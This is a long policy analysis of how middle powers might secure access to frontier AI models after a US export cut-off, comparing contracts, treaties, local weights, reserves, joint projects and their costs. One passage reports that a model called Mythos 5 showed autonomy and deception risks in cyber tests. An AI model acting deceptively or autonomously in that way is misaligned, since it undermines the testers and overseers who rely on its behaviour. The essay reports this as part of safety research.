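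No country drew on the uranium bank in its first years. The bank can still be useful without being drawn on, since a supplier has less reason to threaten a customer who can turn elsewhere. But uranium keeps its value in storage much better than an AI model does. A reserve of models would need new deposits every few months, and each would require the developer's agreement and probably the supplier state's.

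COVAX, the scheme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, shows how a common pool can fail when supplies are short. The vaccine alliance Gavi, the World Health Organization and CEPI, which funds vaccine development, set it up in 2020. Donors funded doses for 92 poorer countries and territories, while richer participants paid for their own. COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, but it only reached one billion, half its target, in mid-January 2022.

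Rich countries outbid the vaccine pool COVAX by signing their own early contracts with manufacturers. COVAX also relied heavily on one Indian producer. When infections surged in India in March 2021, the Indian government held back exports, and deliveries to COVAX resumed only in November. By the time the scheme closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly two billion doses, but many came long after people most needed them.

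A Frontier AI Collaborative could face the same problem. Companies can serve more users without making a new model, but each request needs chips, and a shortage would favour customers who had reserved capacity or could pay more. The Collaborative would need to pay early and buy from companies in more than one country. India's decision also resembles the American one in June 2026. Both governments put their own country's protection first, and money alone would not have changed either decision.

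### Would any guarantee have survived June 2026?

A guarantee of access can be a contract, a treaty, a local copy of the weights, a copy in a neutral reserve, or shared compute. Below, the author tests these five guarantees against the American cut-off of 12 to 30 June. The test assumes that a Canadian hospital group was using Fable 5, that the guarantee was in place before the order, and that Anthropic obeyed it.

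A contract binds the company but not its government. Once the Commerce Department required a licence, Anthropic could not lawfully have served the hospitals, whatever it had promised them. They might have got a refund. They would also have kept access to Anthropic's older models, but so did every other customer. A second contract with another company would have helped more, because the order covered only two Anthropic models.

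A treaty right to service would have bound the US government. But trade treaties commonly let governments set aside their commitments for national security reasons, which officials cited in June. Even if the treaty had no such exception and American law already exempted Canadians from the order, Anthropic might still have switched the model off, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. To prevent that, the two governments would have needed to clear the hospitals and their staff in advance. Without that clearance, Canada would have had a strong legal complaint but no access to Fable 5, and a court was unlikely to settle the matter in 19 days.

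If the weights had been in a Canadian data centre, the model could have kept running after Anthropic shut down its own service. That would have depended on who held the keys, since the local operator would have had to run the model without American approval. The order also covered re-exports, so Washington might have threatened the operator with penalties. Fable 5 was only three days old, so the data centre might still have had an earlier model.

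Washington could also have prevented the transfer of weights. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have given it a say over where companies stored them (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

A neutral reserve would probably not have helped in June. Under the fuel bank's rules, it would have stayed closed because the hospitals could still buy other capable models. It also might not have received a copy of Fable 5 by then. In a longer crisis, the reserve would also need a data centre to run the model before doctors could use it.

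Shared compute would have kept the hospitals' open-weight models running, and the members could have decided who got priority, but it would not have given anyone access to Fable 5.

| Guarantee | What would have kept working in June | What if every American model stopped for a year? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Anthropic's older models, and other companies' models under a second contract | Only models from suppliers outside the United States |
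| Treaty right | Fable 5, if American law exempted users whom both governments had already cleared | Nothing, unless Washington kept its promise |
| Weights in the country | The version already there, if the operator could run it alone | The same version, without updates |
| Neutral reserve | Probably nothing extra | An older model, if the reserve had enough compute |
| Shared compute | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, until the chips needed replacing |

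A second supplier is the cheapest protection against an interruption like the one in June. A country that fears a longer and wider cut-off has more reason to pay for local weights and compute, although the models it could then keep using may be behind the frontier. The models that countries most want to secure, such as Mythos, are also the ones that companies have most reason to keep in their home country.

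### Would wider access spread dangerous abilities?

The main objection to sharing frontier AI is that a model powerful enough to be worth sharing may also be dangerous. Ho and colleagues point out that an AI system able to protect a country's infrastructure could probably help someone attack it. A recipient might misuse the model, imitate it, or fail to protect its weights from theft. O'Keefe adds that a country could leave the agreement and keep the chips and weights it had received. Dennis and colleagues worry that sharing could intensify competition between developers and lead them to take less care.

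Sharing model weights with other countries would add to a security problem that AI companies already have. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but hostile governments are harder to stop. If a company sent its weights to ten countries, a thief would have ten more places to try and might only need to break into the least secure one.

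Supporters of sharing reply that countries and users need not all get the same access. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines sharing money and technology with measures against the spread of dangerous capabilities. Belfield would have inspectors monitor licensed holders of model weights to check that they don't copy the weights or retrain a model in ways that give it dangerous abilities. Ho and colleagues would consider excluding countries likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends.

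A tiered scheme might give the public a closed model with strong protections and let vetted hospitals and power companies use a more capable version. Anthropic's split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worked in a similar way. The scheme could also let a licensed operator in each country hold the weights of an older model.

This is a good reply to the fear of misuse, at least when people use the model through the developer's own service. But the supplier state can use the developer's controls over that service to cut off a hospital. Handing over the weights protects the hospital better but makes misuse harder to stop. O'Keefe says sharing must strengthen recipients and also withstand a recipient breaking the agreement. He treats this as an unsolved design problem.

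Sharing older models could ease the problem, because placing last year's closed model abroad adds less risk if open-weight models already have similar abilities. A hospital could use that model as a backup for translation or record-keeping. An older model would be less useful for cyber defence, because a country that received Mythos a year late might get it after attackers had something similar.

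Conditions on access also need limits. A government that can move a country to a lower tier for poor security might do the same over an unrelated trade dispute. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends tiered access to shared compute with transparent criteria and independent review. Similar rules for access to models would let a country challenge a decision, although the supplier state would have to accept the reviewer's authority.

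### What poorer countries would still lack

In many poor countries, the main obstacle to using AI is a lack of internet access, which a guarantee of uninterrupted service would not fix. Dennis and colleagues noted in 2025 that people in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh count two billion people without internet access, roughly a quarter of the world's population. Stauffacher puts the share at about a third, but the two-billion figure is probably more accurate because it rests on a 2025 count by the UN's telecommunications agency.

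Running models locally requires much more. Stauffacher notes that large data centres need constant power, sometimes a gigawatt or more, in regions where hundreds of millions of people lack basic electricity. A country that adapts an existing model needs far less than one that trains its own, but it still needs chips and reliable power. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI use, describes a "Compute South" of countries that have to rent advanced chips from a few richer ones. Renting avoids the cost of building a data centre, but another government has legal authority over the machines.

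Donated machines also need engineers to run them. Skilled people often leave for better-paid jobs abroad, and local universities may lack the computing power to teach current methods. Stauffacher suggests research grants that people can hold in their home countries, regional centres with guaranteed compute, and funding for datasets in neglected languages.

Some countries have started to pool their resources. Chatham House points to Brazil's AI plan, which supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. An African initiative is developing models in African languages and charges for its services in local currencies, which protects customers from swings in the dollar.

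Larger schemes would need outside money. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* puts the cost of training one large language model at $300–400 million and recommends that development banks help institutions in poorer countries pay for compute. Belfield recounts that before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, a French government commission proposed a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" scheme to finance computing infrastructure in developing countries.

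Ho and colleagues doubt whether supplying AI helps poor countries as effectively as other development spending. That will depend on what each country already has. A health ministry with good internet connections and trained staff may get a lot from cheaper access to a model, while one whose clinics lose power every afternoon would benefit more from repairs to the grid first. Dennis and colleagues recommend that donors start now with basic digital infrastructure and applications for development goals, which carry little risk and don't require agreement on how to share the most powerful models.

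A nearby conflict could also disrupt a regional data centre. Stauffacher reports that attacks on large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the fighting. Countries that pool their compute would be safer with a second site in another region, but this would make the scheme more expensive.

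## Could these states build a frontier system together?

A state that holds a copy of another developer's model still depends on that developer for the next one. It could avoid this by building its own frontier models. Almost no middle power could pay for one alone, so several researchers have proposed that a group of them build one together. This is technically plausible, but the most complete cost estimate is about twenty times what the European Union has committed to AI computing, and the project would need American chips.

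### The case for a joint model

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published in November 2025 by 29 researchers at Oxford and elsewhere, argues that countries outside the United States and China face a choice between dependency and weakness (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). In its account, a country that uses American or Chinese models becomes dependent on the supplier state, which could restrict the service, keep the best models for itself, copy sensitive data or demand better terms of trade. A country could avoid this by using less foreign AI, but it would grow weaker if others used frontier models to raise productivity or improve their armed forces.

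The June order is good evidence for this argument's claim about dependency. The claim about weakness is less certain, because it depends on how much better the newest models are than those anyone can download.

Abecassis and colleagues call the countries that could build together "AI bridge powers". These countries have researchers, data and computing power, but not enough to keep up with the frontier alone. The term is narrower than "middle power", because diplomatic influence doesn't qualify a country. Kenya and Nigeria, which some researchers count as middle powers, would probably not be founders, though the plan allows for research partners with fewer commitments.

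In their blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues use a table adapted from Public AI's *Airbus for AI* to compare a partnership with buying closed models, downloading open ones and backing a national company. They conclude that only a partnership could compete at the frontier and protect sovereignty at a manageable cost. They consider the cost manageable because members would share it, but give no total for the whole programme.

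Countries can share the cost of training a model more easily than the cost of running it. A companion article, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so ten countries that split a $5 billion training bill equally would pay $500 million each. Each country would still have to pay for the chips that serve its own users, and that cost would rise with the number of users.

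Members could contribute different things. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, in *Access is Not Safety*, suggest that Sweden could offer low-carbon electricity, researchers, and a strong technology and finance sector, while others bring larger computing centres or specialised data. They propose starting with a few countries and admitting more once the institutions work. Abecassis and colleagues also propose that members share the cost of having experts label data, since most other training data is already public.

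A member's access to the finished models could depend on its contribution. Governments would oversee the project, but appointed managers would run it without waiting for every member to agree. Abecassis and colleagues leave the exact terms to the founders, so a small contributor could count on some access but would have to negotiate how much, and whether its vote would count as much as Germany's.

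Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that even states with guaranteed access would have a reason to build, because they could then influence how the model behaves. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had behaved alarmingly in cyber tests, showing risks of autonomy and deception more clearly than the institute had seen before. Secure access to Mythos 5 would not have removed those faults. Developers shape such behaviour during training, for example by rewarding honesty, and members of a joint project could take part in those decisions. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that a partnership would not put safety first by default, and its members might be in a hurry.

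### Projects that claim a monopoly

Abecassis and colleagues would exclude both superpowers from the project and let everyone outside it keep building. In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed almost the opposite with MAGIC, the consortium that would run the world's only advanced AI facility under a moratorium on rival projects. A vote in MAGIC would carry more weight than a vote in a middle-power project, because no competitor could make its members' decisions irrelevant. But the United States and China would have to stop their own companies from building frontier models.

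Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a monopoly that the United States would largely control. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The founding members would be the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and South Korea. Members would need the project's permission for any other training run above 10<sup>27</sup> computing operations, ten times California's threshold for a frontier developer. The note is exploratory, and its author has since become more hesitant about the idea.

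Forethought based the design on Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to run a shared system of communications satellites. Members owned shares and voted in proportion to them. The American company Comsat started with about 61%, enough to block any decision. But important decisions needed votes that exceeded the largest member's share by at least 12.5 percentage points, so the United States still needed partners to pass them.

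A permanent agreement replaced these interim terms in 1973. Each member's share was then based on its use of the system, and no member could cast more than 40% of the votes, however large its share. Other countries had joined on unequal terms and obtained better ones within a decade. Forethought's proposal copies this sequence, with interim rules lasting until five years after AGI arrives or until 2045, whichever comes first. This is a bigger gamble than it was with satellites, because if AGI makes its main owner much more powerful, the other members may have less bargaining power when they renegotiate.

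Under Forethought's plan, the United States would hold 52% of the shares and the eight other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone, but major ones, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. All nine founders would together hold 67%, just enough to pass them. The draft treaty doesn't list withdrawing a model among the major decisions, so the United States might be able to repeat its June order by a simple majority.

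The physical arrangements would protect the other founders better than the voting rules would. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, all founders would have access to switches that shut down the data centres, and each would hold an encrypted part of the weights. Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept the switches. Even if it did, a founder could use them to stop the project but could not keep a model running after the others had withdrawn.

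Countries outside the project would get money and some access, as long as they did not attack members or train large models without permission. The project would reserve 10% of its profit for countries in good standing and divide half of that equally among them. If it made $100 billion a year in profit and 190 countries qualified, each would receive about $26 million from that half, plus a payment based on population. Countries outside the project could also pay to use the models it chose to offer, which is roughly their position today.

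### What CERN and Airbus show

European governments have run expensive joint projects for decades. At CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, member states pay roughly according to national income, and each has one vote on the governing Council. Small members therefore have a stronger formal position than they would in a project that tied access to contributions.

CERN also publishes its results, which a frontier AI project could not do freely without giving its methods to rivals or helping people misuse the model. Delays matter less for CERN too, because a particle accelerator that opens two years late can still lead to the discoveries its designers hoped for, while an AI model released two years late may be worse than one anyone can download.

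Airbus is a closer comparison because it had a powerful American competitor. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* uses the example of Airbus to argue for a smaller AI alliance of India, France and Japan, which would combine Indian talent, French low-carbon computing and Japanese precision hardware. The European partners launched Airbus in 1970, and its first airliner flew with American engines. That dependence did not ruin the project, which is mildly encouraging for a coalition that would have to buy American chips.

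Airbus did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003. It could survive the wait because airlines wanted a second supplier and kept their aircraft for decades. Customers can change AI models within days, so a joint project would have much less time to become competitive before its members lost patience. Abecassis and colleagues accept that earlier collaborations were too slow, and they recommend quick decisions and independent managers.

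### What would it cost?

Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the hardware and electricity for the leading training run cost about $480 million in 2025. They assume that this cost multiplies by 2.4 each year:

$0.48 billion × 2.4<sup>3</sup> ≈ $6.6 billion in 2028

Abecassis and colleagues make a similar projection for the cost of the computing cluster, which would rise from $3 billion to about $20.6 billion. Ten rich countries could easily afford these sums. But the training figure leaves out staff costs and covers only one run, and developers make many experimental runs for each model they release. The growth rate may also be too low. They note that Anthropic's chief executive expected runs costing $5–10 billion by 2026, at least four times their projection for that year.

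Just after the June shutdown, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimated in *The Moonshot* (2026) that the whole project would cost about $500 billion over four years. He stresses that his figures are guesses and may be well off, though he thinks they have the right order of magnitude.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in fairly secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
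| Keeping voters' support, through energy subsidies and payments to host regions | $80 billion |
| Staff, including compensation for the company shares they give up | $65 billion |
| Rented computing power and public supercomputers for the early stages | $25 billion |
| Buying parts of existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Electricity supply and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| American coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

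The gap between the two estimates comes mainly from a disagreement about what it takes to stay at the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues put the cost of infrastructure in the tens of billions and hope that clever choices can reduce it. They cite DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came fairly close to the leading models with less money. Leicht replies that the low figures reported for Chinese models cover only the last training run. A serious competitor also needs chips for experiments, for post-training and for the AI agents that now do much of a developer's programming.

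Leicht's reply is convincing on the rough scale of the cost, though not on the exact amount. He reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent a single cluster from xAI, another American developer. Five months' rent is more than Abecassis and colleagues expected the world's leading cluster to cost in 2026. The coalition would have fewer customers to serve than Anthropic, but it would also start years behind.

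Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle should exceed $700 billion in 2026, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, which concludes that no coalition of middle powers could match it. A coalition would not need to, because much of that money pays for computing power that serves billions of users and other companies. Leicht's project would spend about $125 billion a year, close to the average for one of the five companies, but the governments funding it would not have such a company's revenue.

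Governments have so far committed much less. The EU's planned AI Gigafactories, large public-private computing centres, account for €20 billion of investment, or about 5% of Leicht's total. In November 2025 France and Germany announced a Frontier AI Initiative to raise public and private money and recruit 30 leading researchers, according to ECFR. Leicht complains that European institutions have repeatedly scaled back such plans until they were too small to matter. He also doubts that private investors would fill the gap, because the project would have no obvious market at first.

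In the June 2026 interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht estimates that the price of building a frontier system together rises by about $100 billion for every six months that governments wait. At that rate, a coalition that started in December 2026 would need about $600 billion.

### Chips, electricity and people

These states would find it easier to raise money than to get chips. In October 2025, Abecassis and colleagues estimated that the G7 countries other than the United States had AI computing power equivalent to 79,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, compared with 1,079,000 for the United States. These figures cover only known clusters, so they are more useful as a comparison than as a full count. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey estimate that Europe has about a tenth of America's operational AI computing power and expect a substantial gap to remain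 in 2030.

The Gigafactories would help. Abecassis and colleagues expect five of them by 2027, each with more than 100,000 chips. Together they could supply about a sixth of the 3 million chips that Leicht thinks a frontier project needs, if universities and companies gave up their share.

Leicht's 3 million chips would draw 5–6 gigawatts, roughly as much as each of the largest data-centre campuses now planned is intended to draw. No European site can supply that much power, but the project may not need to be on a single site. Distributed training lets data centres in different countries train the same model. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey report that the techniques have matured quickly since 2023. A Swedish centre could use local hydropower while a French one used nuclear power. Nobody has yet shown that the newest of these techniques work at the scale of the largest frontier models.

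Building quickly matters more than finding cheap electricity. In June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment estimated that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. Leicht's project would need the equivalent of 50–60 such centres, so a year lost to permits and grid connections could cost it $25–30 billion. A public project would lose less revenue than a commercial one, but the delay would still put it further behind. Leicht notes that Germany built terminals for imported gas within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis, so European governments can move fast when they feel threatened.

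The supply of researchers looks better, though the evidence is limited. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The count includes people born in France or India who now work in California, so it shows how many researchers the project might recruit rather than how many already work in these states. Citations are also a weak measure of whether someone can manage a huge training run.

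Leicht would therefore hire about seven leaders, 150 senior researchers and 3,000 technical staff, mainly from American developers. Former employees know which methods work, and he compares hiring them to industrial espionage. This approach may stop working as companies keep more of their research secret from their own staff. Even a company with plenty of money can struggle without enough leading researchers, as Abecassis and colleagues think Meta did.

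American companies also supply the best coding agents, and Anthropic already limits the use of its strongest models for building rival ones. The US government could block the sale of chips or agents once it believed the project might succeed. Leicht suggests that member states respond by threatening to withhold the machines and materials that American chip firms need. A joint project could eventually make its members less dependent on the United States, but they would be most exposed to American pressure while building it.

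Because of that pressure, Leicht would begin with the EU, Canada and Australia. He thinks Britain, Japan and South Korea rely too heavily on American security guarantees to be dependable members. Washington could still offer one member generous access to American models in return for leaving. To discourage this, members would pay most of their contribution in advance and forfeit it if they left. Countries outside the core could buy guaranteed access but would not have a full vote. For a poorer country, the joint project would be another foreign supplier, though perhaps a more reliable one.

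Leicht concludes that governments probably won't build a frontier system together. He can't think of a treasury that would gladly pay for a speculative project with no clear customers. In a reply in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praises Leicht's honesty but worries that his essay could become a case for doing nothing. Whether that worry is fair depends on whether a smaller project would be useful.

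### When is a near-frontier model good enough?

Leicht thinks a smaller project would not achieve the one purpose that justifies it. If the United States keeps its best models to itself and those models matter, a coalition with a second-rate model would still be vulnerable. If the United States keeps selling access, the coalition could save money by buying better models. Abecassis and colleagues disagree. They expect that even an unsuccessful attempt would bring researchers home, produce good datasets and improve public services, although they accept that only a competitive model would remove the main risks.

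Leicht's argument leaves out cases where a state loses access only for a month, for one ministry, or for one kind of use. A good local model would be valuable in all these cases, even if it weren't the best in the world. But a state can download such a model instead of training one.

The open-weight models available to everyone are a few months behind the best closed ones. Leicht puts the lag at about four months. In late 2025, Abecassis and colleagues reported a lag of three months for some abilities but more than six in their general comparison. The lag depends on the task, and Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models in the simulated cyberattack.

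A four-month delay matters little when the rest of the work is slow. Leicht imagines an American firm whose AI discovers a useful new material. If a factory needs 24 months to start production, a European firm that makes the same discovery four months later is behind by only a sixth of that time. But if the American firm patents the material first, the European firm may lose the whole market. The delay matters less for record-keeping than for cyber defence.

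Most work is probably closer to record-keeping than to tasks that need the most capable model. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues that models near the frontier are enough for the great majority of uses in manufacturing, health care and shipping, if organisations build them into their work. A Canadian hospital with a slightly older model and well-trained staff may do better than an American hospital that bought the newest model and barely uses it.

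But the lag could grow. Open-weight developers have learned partly by studying closed models and training on their answers, which becomes harder when the best models are available only to selected users. In late May 2026, a handful of American firms had a two-month head start with the most capable model, according to Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*. Abecassis and colleagues also expect national-security agencies to press developers not to publish weights that could help people build weapons.

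### Four possible futures

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that what middle powers do should depend on how fast AI improves and on the "frontier premium", the lead of the best models over open or cheap ones. The paper combines fast or slow progress with a large or small premium to get four scenarios, called Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

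In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. One or a few companies use huge amounts of computing power to build systems that others cannot copy, and they learn to stop rivals from training on their models' answers. The United States keeps its lead in chips and restricts the best models more aggressively than it did in June. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the best hope for some middle powers in this world is to control something in the supply chain that American companies need.

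A joint model would be most valuable if AI progress were fast, but it would also be hardest to build then. Leicht expects the project to need about two years to reach the frontier if all goes well. With fast progress, the frontier would have moved a long way by then, and Washington would have strong reasons to withhold chips.

The prospects are better if progress slows but the best models keep a large lead over those that anyone can download. The coalition would then have time to catch up, and its model would be worth having for years. If the lead is small, a joint frontier model is hard to justify at any speed of progress, because members could download something nearly as good and spend the money on using it.

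No government knows which scenario it will face, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that the two variables affect each other. Progress that depends on enormous computing power would probably be fast and also widen the lead of whoever has the most chips. A middle power could reasonably pay now for investments that are useful in several scenarios, such as data centres, grid connections and teams that can adapt models, and decide later whether to join a full frontier project. Joining later might cost more, though, given the rising price Leicht describes.

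### Acting alone

Many governments have started with national plans instead. Control over how AI is built and used within a country's borders has gone from a niche concern to a widely shared priority, according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*. The usual label, "sovereign AI", can mean anything from training a national model to storing patients' data in a local data centre.

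Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for such strategies, while accepting that nobody can avoid American and Chinese technology altogether. It describes four approaches. A country can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align itself with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several places. The joint project is an ambitious form of sharing sovereignty. Most countries could hedge much sooner, since hedging requires only contracts with different suppliers and the ability to run open models.

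A national strategy also has practical advantages over a joint one. A government can act without waiting for partners, focus on the languages and public services that matter most at home, and keep sensitive data under its own law. Poorer countries that no coalition would invite as founders can still adapt an open model.

National strategies work less well when the aim is to compete at the frontier. Each country pays for similar computing centres and trains similar models, none large enough. The benefits can also leave the country. Public AI points out that Silo, a Finnish AI company, had used Finnish and European public supercomputers before the American chip company AMD bought it. In a joint project, members could keep ownership in public hands for longer. Leicht suggests that governments hold the shares at first and sell some only if the project succeeds, as with Airbus.

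### Would another builder make the race worse?

A joint project would add a well-funded competitor to a race that many of the project's supporters consider dangerous. Forethought's case for a monopoly rests partly on this concern. A single developer could slow down for a few months at a critical moment without losing its lead, ban especially dangerous uses and keep the weights more secure. Each additional developer makes it harder for the others to pause and adds another set of weights that could be stolen.

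Supporters reply that a public project, with less need to please investors or win market share, could compete by spending more on reliability and allowing more outside scrutiny. Abecassis and colleagues hope this would attract researchers who dislike working in secretive companies, and that other developers would then have to raise their standards to keep such researchers.

That could happen, but the coalition would face its own pressures. Finance ministers who had borrowed hundreds of billions would want results before the next election, and managers who were a year behind would be tempted to shorten safety tests. Leicht's plan leaves little room for caution, because he wants to copy the structure of today's leading companies and reach the frontier before political support fades.

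The project's effect on the race would depend on how well it did. If it stayed a year behind, American and Chinese developers would have little reason to hurry, but its members would also have little protection. Catching up would protect them better and worry their rivals more. Members could reduce the danger by agreeing, before the project began, to accept outside inspection and to pause if the other leading developers did. They would then have something to offer in negotiations over a slowdown, unlike countries without a frontier model.

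Forethought suggests that other democracies could also use the plan as leverage, by threatening to build an "Airbus for AGI" unless the United States gave them a share in its own project. They might never have to spend the $500 billion, but the threat would work only if Washington believed they could raise it.

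## Why might the United States and China refuse?

American and Chinese companies build almost all frontier models, so an agency with authority over developers needs the consent of the United States or China. A guarantee of access also needs the consent of whichever government could order a service to stop. Neither superpower has offered either. President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). China supports international bodies and has founded one, but has shown no wish to let foreign inspectors into its companies.

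### The American reasons

American officials mainly worry about losing to China. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to Office of Senator Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). In April he had estimated the American lead at three to six months, the Miami Herald reported. On that estimate, an international review that held back American models for six months while Chinese developers carried on could erase the lead.

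The lead also matters to the armed forces. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that the Pentagon is using AI weapons and Anthropic's Claude in the war against Iran. In November 2026 more than 120 countries met in Geneva to negotiate over autonomous weapons. Nearly 100 of them pushed for binding rules soon, but the United States, Israel and Russia objected. Because the talks require consensus, the countries settled for two more years of work on rules that may be optional. Negotiations over an AI agency could end the same way if they also required consensus.

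US officials also fear theft. In spring 2026 the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. An inspectorate with Chinese members would give Chinese intelligence another way to try to steal it.

The administration already distrusted international bodies before the events of 2026. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House complained that many international efforts on AI promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had influenced some of them. It preferred to export American technology to countries willing to join an American-led alliance.

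A presidential order issued with the plan created the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages that include chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications. The Commerce Department selects some, and the government helps finance and promote them abroad. Buyers may get good technology on good terms, but the packages must comply with US export controls, so a new control could interrupt a sale the government had promoted.

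Singapore's recent experience shows that partnership with the United States guarantees little. On 15 November 2026 it joined the United States and eight other countries in a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The next day, the Commerce Department announced the chip rule that put Singapore under new licence requirements.

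The Trump administration accepts outside checks on American AI companies if they are voluntary. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, NDTV Profit reported, though Trump called it "morally binding". Weeks earlier he had asked American companies not to slow down, and before meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

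These reasons differ in strength. Fear of falling behind is a good reason to reject limits that bind only American companies, but a poor one to reject limits that also bind Chinese companies. Officials who regard China as the main danger should want inspectors there. The risk of theft counts against foreign inspectors in laboratories, but much less against certification of national regulators. The complaint that institutions are slow is more convincing, since the IAEA took almost nine years to get uranium into a fuel bank its Board had already approved.

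The June order also showed that the administration accepts government control of AI models in principle, though it objects to sharing that control with other governments.

### The Chinese reasons

China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries including China signed the founding agreement in Shanghai (Gokce 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). The founders include Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia. Kazakhstan also signed the Norwegian and Finnish Call two months later, so at least one government saw no need to choose between them.

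Xi presented the organisation as an answer to the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars. In the same speech he opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He presumably meant American chip controls, but the criticism applies equally to the June order.

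WAICO has a founding agreement, members and a headquarters in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives its stated aims as promoting cooperation and keeping AI beneficial, safe and fair. These aims include neither a power to inspect developers nor a duty to supply anyone with a model. Signing is also an early step, since most treaty organisations start work only after enough governments have ratified the agreement. WAICO is therefore better evidence of the kind of organisation China wants to lead than of what such an organisation can do.

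An agency with inspectors would be much harder for China to accept, because China has long been wary of intrusive inspection. In the negotiations over the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty, it wanted any on-site inspection to require approval from two-thirds of the executive council. The compromise requires approval from 30 of the council's 51 members. In September 2026 China also voted against the IAEA resolution reporting Iran to the Security Council.

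To compile a register of AI chips, inspectors would have to count the advanced chips in Chinese data centres, and they would learn how many had arrived despite American export controls. If that information reached Washington, the Commerce Department could close the gaps that let them through. China therefore has good reason to refuse a register as long as the United States restricts its chip supply, even if it has no dangerous project to hide.

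China also objects to rules written by the United States. Bessent gave it some grounds for this objection in May 2026, when he said Washington would put American practices and values into its approach to AI and "then roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. China's foreign ministry wants the UN to have a central role instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. This would suit China because it has a veto in the Security Council and many partners in the General Assembly.

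China's appeal to fairness is partly self-interested. China has also kept AI technology from a rival by blocking the American company Meta from buying a Chinese-founded AI agent tool, as TAG24 notes. But many states that distrust China would agree that one country shouldn't decide alone when its security justifies cutting off everyone else.

### Why keeping a choice is attractive

A supplier state would accept a binding guarantee of access only if it gained more than it lost:

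others' restraint + legitimacy + inspection of its rival > leverage given up + added risk of misuse

Under this arrangement, recipients refrain from building dangerous systems or letting criminals use them, other countries are willing to accept the supplier's leading position as legitimate, and the supplier learns from inspections what its rival is doing. In return, the supplier gives up its freedom to stop the service, either to protect itself first or to extract a concession. It also takes on more risk, because it could no longer quickly cut off a recipient that misused the model or failed to protect the weights.

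Suppose American officials score the benefits and drawbacks of the guarantee. They value restraint at 3, legitimacy at 2 and inspection of China at 4, a total of 9. They put the lost leverage at 5 and the added risk at 2, a total of 7. On these scores, the guarantee appears worth accepting.

But Washington can get some of these gains without promising anything. A country that can buy American models has less reason to build its own, and it may support American leadership to stay on good terms with its supplier. If discretionary access already brings 60% of the first two gains, a guarantee adds only the other 40%:

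0.4 × (3 + 2) + 4 = 6, which is less than 7

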